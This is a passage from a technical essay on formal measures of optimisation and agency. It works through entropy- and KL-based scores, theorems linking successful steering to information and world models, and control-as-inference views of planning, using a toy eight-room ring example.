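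Wentworth's bits do not give a fixed scale for comparing systems, because utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all of an agent's utilities leaves its choices unchanged but, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, doubles the differences in code length. In the ring, the planner's saving over the untouched world would rise from about 5.7 bits to 11.4.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023) sets out requirements for a measure without this problem. The score must vary continuously and not depend on the unit or zero point of utility. It must be zero when expected utility stays the same, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. The score for a random mixture of two results must be the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. The post proves that the only measures meeting these requirements are expected utility with a particular choice of unit and zero point. It presents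 this as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting new measure that meets them all.

Optimisation power fails three of the requirements. It gives the untouched world in the table an average of 0.375 bits instead of zero. It can also give a higher score to an action with a lower expected utility. For example, if three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

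Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up the averaging requirement. An action's score is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that could have produced an equally good result, so needless disruption does not raise the score. *Optimisation Measures* calculates the disturbance as a KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from the default distribution with a code built for the new one. If only room 3 has any value, the sampled predictor scores 1.04 bits. The planner's score is infinite, because its result gives zero probability to rooms that were possible under the default. This version therefore cannot rank systems that each guarantee their single best outcome, however small their targets are, but a version with a different measure of disturbance could.

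### Why long horizons need feedback

Suppose the counter now has to stay in room 3 over many steps, but at each step something shifts it one room clockwise with probability 0.1 or one room anticlockwise with probability 0.1. After one step, it has an 80% chance of still being in room 3, and the entropy of its position is 0.92 bits. If nobody corrects it, after ten steps the chance falls to 29% and the entropy rises to 2.52 bits. After fifty steps, the entropy is within 0.01 bits of the maximum of 3, so the initial steering has almost no remaining effect on where the counter is.

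In the ring, a list of moves chosen in advance would rotate the distribution without narrowing it, because each move shifts every possible position by the same amount. In other systems, a controller can sometimes reduce entropy without observing anything, as ear plugs do with noise. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a theorem about how much more a controller can achieve by observing.

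A controller that observes the counter at each step can return it to room 3 before the next disturbance. The entropy after each disturbance is then 0.92 bits, however long the task lasts. The cross-entropy under the goal model that gives room 3 a probability of 0.93 stays at 1.41 bits, while the uncorrected counter's climbs towards 5.83 bits. If the controller observes the counter only every tenth step, the entropy reaches 2.52 bits before each correction.

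The trained policy's table does as well here as the planner, and even the sampled predictor does not drift if a program runs it on the current room at every step. The predictor still sends the counter to room 3 or room 6 with the usual probabilities, and the entropy after the disturbance stays at 1.80 bits. The predictor's own variation accounts for 0.88 bits and the disturbance for 0.92. Stable behaviour over a long horizon is therefore evidence of feedback, but not of search.

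It is less clear how to score the whole sequence. Adding up the entropy that the controller removes at each step gives about 92 bits over a hundred steps, which measures the work done. Comparing the final entropy with the 3 bits of an uncorrected counter gives a reduction of only 2.08 bits, which measures how much difference that work made to the final position. *Optimisation Measures* identifies sequences as the most interesting direction for further work, but does not settle how to combine the scores.

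### Choosing the variables

The apparent size of a target depends on how someone describes the system. Adam Gleave pointed out that one could add to Flint's description any number of dummy variables that reset to zero at each step. Each one would enlarge the basin of attraction but leave the target set the same size. Similarly, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero would seem more powerful if the variable had more digits.

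Suppose the description of the ring also includes ten random switches that all reset to "off". The entropy of the planner's world now falls from 13 bits to zero, although the planner controls the counter no better than before. Measures that include a goal can avoid this inflation. If the goal doesn't involve the switches, 1,024 of the 8,192 combined states have the counter in room 3, which is still one in eight, so the planner's optimisation power stays at 3 bits. A goal model that treats all switch settings alike adds 10 bits to the code for every state, so the differences between systems also stay the same. The inflation returns if the goal includes having the switches off.

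Gleave suggested preferring the simplest description, but thought observers might still disagree about which one was simplest. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* instead argues that the space of possible configurations is part of an observer's picture of the world, and that an observer has no reason to include dummy variables in that space. This makes the measure relative to the observer, which the post accepts because its aim is to help an observer form expectations.

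This leaves open what counts as a small target. If "small" means improbable, the target stops being small as soon as the observer learns that an effective optimiser is present. Optimisation power instead uses the probability the target would have without the optimiser. In the comments on *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, one of its writers agrees that this may be enough, but warns that the distribution without the optimiser can be hard to specify.

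A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considered choosing the default distribution to be most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A good default distribution would have to reflect that difference, so it would already contain much of what the measure was supposed to explain.

Even with sensible variables, a system can pass or fail Flint's test depending on the target. Flint says a satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return. One reader replied that it does qualify if the target is a pile of wreckage on the ground, since air resistance brings satellites down from many different orbits. Thrusters that maintain the satellite's orbit are part of the optimising system if the target is that orbit, but a disturbance if the target is the wreckage.

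With continuous variables, the choice of coordinates also matters. Entropy is usually extended to these variables as *differential entropy*. For a counter that is equally likely to be anywhere on a one-metre track, differential entropy is 0 bits if we measure position in metres and 6.64 bits if we measure it in centimetres. On a half-metre track, measured in metres, it is −1 bit. Comparing the distribution with a reference distribution can remove the dependence on coordinates, but then somebody has to choose the reference.

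### Balls and bottle caps

Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets the definition, and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball rolls back down if somebody moves it up the slope, but it cannot get past a barrier. A capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The ball and robot together are therefore more robust against obstacles in the valley than the ball alone, but they are vulnerable to small faults in the robot.

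Yudkowsky's test is stricter. If we can predict both the ball's path and its resting place from gravity, attributing a goal to the ball has no benefit. Robustness and retargetability also help distinguish the ball from the planner. Changing one number in the planner sends the counter to another room, but no tiny change to the ball would make it roll to another part of the valley.

Flint's definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin of attraction. This excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water inside but does not bring back any that has escaped. It also excludes some systems that seem to have goals. One reader imagined a very capable AI that only aims to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible, and stops trying once somebody disturbs the set. The AI's target set and basin are identical, even though it might work very hard to prevent the disturbance.

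### Goals with high entropy

Some systems succeed by increasing entropy. A card-shuffling machine takes a new deck in a known order and ideally makes every possible order equally likely, which raises the entropy of the order from zero to about 226 bits.

Poker players also need to be unpredictable, because an opponent could exploit a player who never bluffed. Game theorists describe such play with a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each available move. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* reports that players can now use AI to find the optimal strategy.

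Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards, has many equilibria with different rates of bluffing. *The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) examines programs that solve such small games and tend to select the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Kuhn poker seemed to be an exception, because one program settled on a bluffing value of 0.180 instead of the maximum-entropy value of 0.201. Leal argues that this discrepancy is a removable artefact.

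One can reply that a poker player cares about winnings, not the moves themselves. Over thousands of hands, an expert can be almost certain to finish ahead of a weak opponent while keeping each move hard to predict, so the entropy of the moves alone is the wrong measure of how far the player steers the outcome.

This reply does not work for the shuffling machine, because its purpose is to create disorder. If the goal model gives every order of the deck the same probability, the KL and entropy terms add up to 226 bits whether or not the machine shuffles. Shuffling lowers the KL term from 226 bits to zero and raises the entropy term by the same amount, so the KL divergence alone does measure the machine's success. Expected utility over single decks cannot express the goal, because no individual order is better than another. One would have to assign utilities to long records of many deals, in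 which a machine that kept producing the same order would be easy to spot.

### Where the entropy goes

The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so different starting states of an isolated system lead to different later states. Such a system therefore cannot bring many exact states to one, and its total entropy tends to increase, which seems to rule out steering.

Yudkowsky replies that steering moves entropy from the things somebody cares about to somewhere else. If a switch determines whether the world survives and its position is unknown, forcing it to the safe setting requires moving one bit of entropy elsewhere. That bit could leave as a photon of waste heat, which nobody cares about.

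Daniel C, who works on algorithmic thermodynamics with Aram Ebtekar, describes three ways for an agent to lower the entropy of part of the world. It can release waste heat into its surroundings. It can measure that part and store the result, which moves the entropy into its own memory. Or it can use information it already shares with that part.

In the ring, the counter's initial position has 3 bits of entropy. If the planner's memory holds an exact copy of that position, the counter and memory together still have only 3 bits, because the memory duplicates the counter's information. The planner can use its copy to move the counter to room 3. The counter then has no entropy and the memory still has 3 bits, so the total is unchanged. If the planner later wants to clear its memory for another trip, it must transfer those 3 bits to something else.

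The algorithmic version also tries to remove the observer from the definition of entropy. Ordinary entropy depends on a probability distribution, which can make an agent's capacity to steer seem to depend on somebody else's beliefs about it. Algorithmic thermodynamics instead uses the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the state, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. An agent can store new measurements in a memory filled with zeros, which has low complexity, but a memory full of random digits has high complexity and no computation can compress it to make room. The result depends on the programming language, but Daniel C argues that the effect is small for realistic choices.

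This approach helps with dummy variables. If the ten switches exist only in somebody's description, they store no physical information and should not count. If they are real and start in a random arrangement, resetting them removes about 10 bits, which must go elsewhere. The answer still depends on how physical states are divided into distinguishable groups, and no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. The measure also doesn't identify a goal. Descriptions of the counter in room 3 and room 6 have almost the same complexity, so distinguishing the intended room from the wrong one requires a preference or a goal model.

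## What successful steering implies about knowledge of the world

A controller that returns the counter to room 3 after every disturbance must get information about where the counter is. It may also need information about what its moves do. Several theorems make this exact by setting a lower limit on the information a system must have, given how well it steers.

They measure knowledge in bits. The *mutual information* between two variables is the number of bits that one reveals about the other:

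I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the average entropy that X still has once A is known. Let X be the counter's starting room and A the shift. The planner makes a different shift from each of the eight rooms, so anyone who sees its shift can work out the room, and the mutual information is 3 bits. If a controller always makes the same shift, it is zero.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

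Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published the basic result in 2004. Let X be the state before an action A, and Y the state after it. A *blind* policy chooses A without any information about X, perhaps at random. A *sighted* policy uses some information about X. For any policy,

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

The left side is the entropy the policy removes. ΔH_blind is the most entropy any blind policy could remove from any starting distribution. This term accounts for what the environment does by itself, as when every ball rolls to the bottom of the same valley.

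*Proof Explained*, a commentary on the theorem, sets out the argument. Sort all the cases by the action taken. Within the group where the action was a, a blind policy that always takes a would have produced the same results, so the entropy removed within that group is at most ΔH_blind. (The starting states in one group need not have the same distribution as the starting states overall, which is why ΔH_blind has to cover every starting distribution.) Averaging over the groups gives

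H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ ΔH_blind

Learning the action cannot raise the average entropy of Y, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A). Therefore H(X) − H(Y) is at most H(X) − H(X | A) + ΔH_blind, which equals I(X; A) + ΔH_blind.

In the ring, blind shifts can't lower the entropy, so ΔH_blind is zero. A controller that takes the counter from 3 bits of entropy to none therefore needs at least 3 bits of information about where the counter started. The planner and the trained policy both have exactly 3 bits. The sampled predictor removes 2.12 bits of entropy, and its moves carry exactly 2.12 bits of information about the starting room. A controller that can see only which half of the ring the counter is in has one bit, so it can't get the entropy below 2 bits.

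A controller needs new information throughout a long task. When random disturbances add 0.92 bits at each step, a controller that returns the counter to room 3 each time needs at least 0.92 bits of new information per step. It can't get this information beforehand because the disturbances haven't happened yet.

A policy often uses much more information than the theorem guarantees. In one example in *Proof Explained*, a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and a player enters another. If the strings match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, it is the computer's string. A player who can't see any of the computer's string can remove at most 1 bit of entropy. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem then guarantees only that this player has at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player has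 4. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the guarantee for the same player rises to 3 bits.

A policy can also have the right information and respond to it wrongly. When the moves in the ring reverse, the trained policy's shifts still carry 3 bits about the counter's starting room, but they remove only 1 bit of entropy.

### Staying at home

The blind baseline can be too high to reveal what an agent knows. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and somebody needs to go out suitably equipped, with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. They can go out with the umbrella, go out without it, or stay at home. Let Y record whether they went out suitably equipped. A person who succeeds 99% of the time clearly knows something about the weather. But a person who always stays at home makes Y perfectly predictable without any information about the weather, because the answer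 is always no. This blind policy removes the full bit of entropy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the person who succeeds 99% of the time knows anything about the weather.

The problem arises because entropy measures only how predictable the result is, regardless of whether it is the wanted one. Replacing entropy with expected utility in the same inequality does not help, because the baseline can use any starting distribution. In the ring, it could start the counter in room 2, shift it by 1 and reach room 3 every time. No sighted policy could gain more than that, so we could never use the inequality to show that a policy had any information.

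A generalisation from 2026 measures success against a *goal distribution* G, which gives the probabilities that the outcomes should have in each starting state. A policy's loss L is the average KL divergence of G from the outcomes that the policy produces. Let L_blind be the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve from the actual starting distribution. Then

I(X; A) ≥ L_blind − L − correction

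where the correction is zero for perfect steering and otherwise at most of the order of √L.

In the umbrella example, G assigns probability 1 to being suitably equipped. Staying at home now has an infinite loss. The best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. A person who is always right must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

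The 99% case shows why the correction is needed. If errors are equally common in rain and in dry weather, the loss is about 0.01 bits, which is 0.99 bits better than the coin. The person's choices carry only 0.92 bits about the weather, so the inequality would be false without a correction of at least 0.07 bits.

This version also handles goals with high entropy. A blind card-shuffling machine can match its goal distribution exactly, so L_blind is zero and the machine needs no information about the order of the deck. When the goal is the 70/30 split between rooms 3 and 6, however, every blind policy that starts from a random room has a loss of at least 2.12 bits, which is exactly the amount of information that the sampled predictor has.

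One can also compare a policy with a blindfolded copy of itself. Record how often it takes each action, then imagine drawing actions with the same frequencies but without regard to what it observed, O. Write P(Y | do(A)) for the outcomes this would produce. The *do-divergence theorem* gives

KL( P(Y) ‖ P(Y | do(A)) ) ≤ I(O; A)

The theorem holds because the two situations differ only in whether actions depend on observations, and outcomes cannot differ by more than the complete records of observations, actions and outcomes do. The blindfolded copy of the person with the umbrella is right half the time, and the divergence between being right 99% and 50% of the time gives a bound of 0.92 bits, which equals the true amount. The theorem also applies to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens and closes a tiny door to collect all the molecules of a gas on one side of a box. With n molecules,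 the demon's actions must carry at least about n bits of information about its observations. To calculate this bound, the observer needs to know how often the policy takes each action, whereas L_blind depends only on the environment and the goal.

### Is every good regulator a model?

These bounds concern the state of the world, but a planner also has a map from which it can work out where a move will lead. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem is famous for the conclusion that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

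In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that this *good regulator theorem* establishes much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a controller that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret the policy as a model because it assigns an action to every state, but it could assign the same action to all of them. If the ring had a button that sent the counter to room 3 from anywhere, a device that always pressed it would be a perfect regulator but contain no information about the counter.

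John Wentworth discussed this gap in 2021. One fix is to make the controller store what it observes before it learns its goal. If the goal is only to reach an even-numbered room, a controller without the button only needs to remember whether the counter started in an odd or an even room. If the goal could be any room, the controller has to remember the exact starting room, because if it stored two starting rooms as the same memory, it would miss the goal from at least one of them. The variety of goals a controller has to serve forces it to represent the world in detail.

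Achieving even a single goal requires some knowledge of what actions do. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, and so treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for some reward that differs between states. There are mⁿ such policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning the optimal policy therefore provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment.

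With eight rooms and eight moves, that is 24 bits, or 3 for each entry in the trained policy's table. A full description of such an environment would take 448 separate probabilities, so the table leaves almost all of the environment unspecified. The figure also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knew that the moves were shifts, but not whether they went clockwise or anticlockwise, would learn only one bit.

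### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at enough goals must contain a world model in the stronger sense that an observer can recover the probability of every transition, to within a known error, from the agent's choices alone.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state completely and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses actions based on a goal and the history so far. Goals consist of conditions to satisfy now, at the next step or eventually. These can form sequences, and the number of conditions in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps, or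 find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, the robot has to weigh the chance that the repair fails against the chance that no engineer is around.

The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If p is the true probability of a transition, the observer's estimate p̂ then satisfies

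|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The extraction procedure uses either-or goals to estimate the probabilities of moves between rooms. Suppose that a shift of 1 from room 5 moves the counter to room 6 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in place, and that an observer wants to find this probability. The agent chooses between two tasks, each of which involves making that shift from room 5 twenty times. In one, it must begin with move A and then reach room 6 at most k times. In the other, it must begin with move B and then reach room 6 more than k times. The opening move serves only to show which task the agent chose.

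An agent that knows the odds picks the task it is more likely to complete. There is a 39% chance of at most 13 arrivals and a 58% chance of at most 14, so the agent begins with B for every k up to 13 and with A from 14 onwards. The switch at 14 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability of an arrival. The observer can repeat this for every transition without seeing the environment.

Twenty repetitions make a goal of depth 41, because each repetition involves two conditions and the opening move adds one more. For a perfect agent, the error is then at most 0.10, and at depth 401 it is at most 0.03. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success would need depth 401 to guarantee an error of at most 0.10. The bound is less informative for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 41 is 0.007, seven times the probability, so an agent can be very capable without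 knowing how likely unusual events are.

The long horizon is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not know the transition probabilities, since even perfect performance on such goals puts no useful limit on any one of them. Its choices can show which action is most likely to work, but it would choose the best available action whether that action works 90% or 30% of the time. (The bits that Harwood and colleagues count can include such rankings, so the two results are compatible.) Goals with many repetitions require the agent to compare a probability with a count.

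Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the formal guarantee put no limit on the recovered model's error. Still, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests the procedure may also work for agents that are only good on average, though the test environment was very small.

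The recovered model describes the real environment because the theorem assumes success in the real environment. If one instead assumes that the agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. The procedure would return an outdated map of the ring if that were the map the planner used.

The theorem covers new goals in an unchanging world. Richens and Everitt showed earlier, in 2024, that agents that can adapt when the world itself changes must have a causal model, which is a stronger requirement. If two features of the world always vary together, an agent can predict both and reach its goals without knowing which influences the other, but it needs to know once somebody starts changing one of them directly.

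### Randomised, partly sighted and patchy agents

Real agents often randomise and seldom see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. With a randomised policy, the observer looks for the point where one opening move becomes more likely than the other. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that ignored the odds and chose between the two tasks by tossing a coin would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantees are also weaker. For the shift in the example, with twenty repetitions and δ = 0.1, the error limit is 0.21, compared with 0.11 for a deterministic agent.

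Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic. The agent is given a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. When a shift works with probability 0.7, a perfect agent prefers three successes in a row (34%) to a single failure (30%), but prefers the single failure to four successes in a row (24%). These two choices show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. The method's error falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

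The extension to partial observation applies, surprisingly, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually make the required visits, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. Only the first action requires knowledge, and for that the agent has to know the odds but needn't be able to tell which state it is in. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. The result might also be false if delay were penalized.

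A more practical worry is that no real agent is competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any fixed success ratio, an imperfect deterministic policy that responds only to the current state and goal will fall below that ratio at some depth. Small shortfalls can multiply over a long task, just as uncorrected errors do. This limits what one can conclude from the formula of Richens and colleagues, where the error vanishes as n grows with δ held fixed, because imperfect agents of this kind can't keep δ fixed as n grows indefinitely.

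Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, and ask the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 arrivals. If the agent performs well on those goals, with δ below one half, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

The limit is 0.056 when n = 20, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.7. The agent's imperfection accounts for 0.026 of this, and that part remains however large n becomes.

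This approach suits tasks that depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting an order. An agent may understand those steps perfectly but have a completely wrong model of the rest of the site. But the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of steps that someone has already measured.

### Knowledge without search

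All these results concern information, and a system can hold information without searching. The ring has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 transition probabilities, so testing each with twenty either-or goals takes 10,240 questions. Somebody could compute the one-bit answers in advance and store them in a table, along with a list of the moves that lead from each room to each other room. This system would pass the extraction test, and an observer could recover the map of the ring from it, even though it would never compare two courses of action. Richens and colleagues likewise note that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

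The theorems imply that a trained policy that is good at reaching many kinds of distant goals must contain the relevant facts about how the world works. This holds for both direct and amortised optimisation, so the theorems do not decide between them.

The remaining open question, which researchers call the *agent structure problem*, is when successful steering implies that a system contains both a world model and a search process that uses it. *Proof Explained* lists a version of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem for knowledge of the dynamics as a desirable extension. The results on transition probabilities partly provide this, but none of them shows that a system contains a search process.

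A natural next step is to limit the system's memory, which favours systems that work out their moves when they need them over systems that look them up in a table. A table of moves for every start and goal in the ring has 64 entries. If twenty features of the map could each have two settings, a table covering every combination would need about 67 million entries. A planner would only need to store the current settings and compute its moves from them.

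Even this would not prove that they search. In the ring, the right shift is always the number of the goal room minus the number of the current room, counting round the ring. A program that does this subtraction can reach any room from any other and handle reversed moves by changing a sign. It is smaller than the table, uses correct knowledge of how moves work, and considers only one candidate. A theorem showing that good steering implies search would also have to exclude shortcuts like this, perhaps by considering problems for which no short formula exists. Until then, determining whether a particular trained network searches requires experiments on the network itself.

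## Whether choosing actions is a form of inference

Several lines of research treat planning how to change the world to fit a goal as the same operation as updating probabilities to fit the world. They treat success as if it had already been observed, and choose actions by computing a posterior given that evidence. If this view is right, asking a good enough predictor a suitable question would be enough to make it an agent.

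### Success as evidence

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews the main version of this idea, *control as inference*. A *trajectory* τ is a whole sequence of states and actions. We start with an agent that acts at random, so every possible trajectory has some probability. We then attach an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, recording whether the step was "optimal", and set the probability of a yes to exp(r), where r is the reward for the step and exp(r) means e to the power r. (This requires rewards of zero or less, which we can arrange by subtracting the highest reward from all of them.) If we now suppose that every step was optimal, the rule for posteriors gives

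p(τ | success) ∝ p(τ) · exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In a world without chance, the trajectory with the highest total reward becomes the most probable, and the others become exponentially less probable as their reward falls.

For one move in the ring, let the reward be 0 in room 3 and −1 elsewhere. The posterior gives the correct shift a probability of 1/(1 + 7/e), or 28%. Dividing all rewards by a *temperature* below 1 concentrates the posterior on that shift. A temperature of 0.2 raises the probability to 95%, and 0.1 raises it to 99.97%. As the temperature approaches zero, the posterior approaches the planner's choice.

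For longer tasks, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state s and action a, it computes Q(s, a), the logarithm of the probability that every step from there on is optimal. Without chance events,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), with V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the sum covers the next actions a′. Standard planning algorithms use the same recursion, except that V is the largest Q instead of this softened maximum. The resulting policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions.

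### Reward with a penalty for change

Developers of language models often use a similar objective. They start with a base model π₀ and train a policy π to earn reward without moving too far from it:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a whole text, E_π is the average over texts that π writes, and β is the price of moving away from the base model. Logarithms are natural. To find the best policy, we define

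π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log π*(x) − β log π₀(x) + β log Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that π* has the form of a posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the ring, suppose the base policy is the sampled predictor, which sends the counter to room 3 in 70% of cases and to room 6 in 30%, and the reward is 1 for room 6 and 0 for room 3.

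| β | Probability of room 6 |
|---|---|
| Very large | 30% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |

With β = 0.5, for example, the weights are 0.7 for room 3 and 0.3 × e² = 2.22 for room 6, so the policy chooses room 6 with probability 2.22/2.92 = 0.76. β therefore sets where the policy falls between prediction and optimisation. With a very large β, the policy copies the records, and with a β near zero, it only maximises the reward.

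Rooms that the base policy never visits keep a probability of zero however high their reward is, for the same reason that a perfect predictor can't produce a textbook from 2100. But a language model rarely gives a text a probability of exactly zero. If a text has a base probability of one in a million and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other text, it gets more than half of the probability once β falls below about 0.07.

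Without the penalty, the optimal policy writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues say this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, and they cite losses of fluency and variety in tasks from translation to writing code. They also cite a training method that approaches a target distribution in a way that isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, and does about as well as training with the penalty. They conclude that the penalised objective works because it moves the model towards a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

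Their reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For a model that never swears, a developer can set the target as the base model's distribution with every text containing a swear word removed. They can then either train a network towards that target (amortised inference) or keep the base model and discard samples that contain swear words at each use (direct inference).

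In practice the match with Bayesian inference is looser. The formula describes the end point of training, which developers may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from where it started. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

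### Preferences as expected observations

*Active inference*, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed in neuroscience, goes further and uses one set of equations for perception and action. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explained to Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that, in this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report. If a person predicts holding a cup of tea and the hand is empty, the person can remove the error by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup.

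In Kulveit's account, preferences are expectations that evidence can't revise. For example, evolution has fixed an expectation of normal body temperature. As people learn about the weather, this fixed expectation leads them to expect to be wearing something warm when they go out in the cold, so they pick up a jacket. Kulveit says the account of perception is now fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but its extension to action is less widely accepted.

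To make this exact, let p̃(o) be the probability of an observation o in the agent's biased model, which favours the observations that the agent wants. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

G = −E[log p̃(o)] − expected information gain

The first term is the average code length of the observations under a goal model, as in Wentworth's account of utility. The second is the amount of information the agent expects its observations to provide about the hidden state of the world. If two plans have the same first term, but only one reveals which of eight equally likely rooms holds a hidden counter, that plan scores 3 bits lower and the agent prefers it.

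Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace the differences between the two theories to where the goal enters. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds the goal as imaginary evidence. Active inference builds the goal into the model, which then predicts that the agent will get what it wants. They find that only this second arrangement produces the information-gain term, while control as inference explores by acting at random. (A planner that looks several steps ahead also gathers information if this will raise its reward later. Active inference gives information a value of its own.)

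*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) finds a more general reason for information-seeking exploration. For example, an agent's goal distribution might be split 70/30 between rooms 3 and 6. The agent can either match that split or always go to room 3. An objective based on matching rewards the agent for keeping its future observations varied, and this reward gives rise to the information-gain term.

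Active inference and control as inference are easy to convert into each other. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from control as inference in a partly hidden world. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a version that keeps an ordinary model of observations and multiplies it by a separate factor for preferred observations.

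Filan objected that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit: beliefs should change to match the world, while desires lead people to change the world. A person who expects to see a cup could remove the error by looking at a photograph of one, and the theory has to explain why that doesn't count. Kulveit's answer relies on the fixed expectations and on the similar mathematics of filling in sensations and filling in muscle positions. But an expectation that evidence can't revise behaves like a desire, so the theory still distinguishes beliefs from desires, by whether an expectation is open to revision.

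### Crediting luck

Chance events cause a more serious problem. Suppose a lottery ticket pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another choice always pays 90. Only the ticket can return 100, so conditioning on a return of 100 selects the ticket with certainty, although it pays only 1 on average.

Exponential weights have the same flaw. If the two choices start out equally likely, the probability of choosing the ticket is 2.7% at a temperature of 10 but 99.5% at a temperature of 1, so pursuing reward more sharply makes the choice worse here. Levine explains that the posterior changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of actions. Given success, the ticket almost always wins, so the agent chooses as if it could influence the draw.

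Levine fixes this by holding the chances at their true values and letting only the policy change. The recursion then uses the expected value of the next state, and the sure payment is more probable than the ticket at every temperature. This is still approximate inference, because it finds the distribution closest to the posterior among those a policy can produce. But the result is no longer the posterior itself, which Levine calls a little unsatisfying. The same caution applies to the formula for π*, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves for an agent's whole trajectories. Policies cannot produce every distribution over trajectories if chance decides part of them.

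Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, conclude that planning is a separate type of inference, with its own weights on the entropy terms. They find that the types earlier researchers used are adequate only where there is little randomness. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by computing a posterior over policies and weighting each policy by its expected return, so the ticket counts for 1, not 100.

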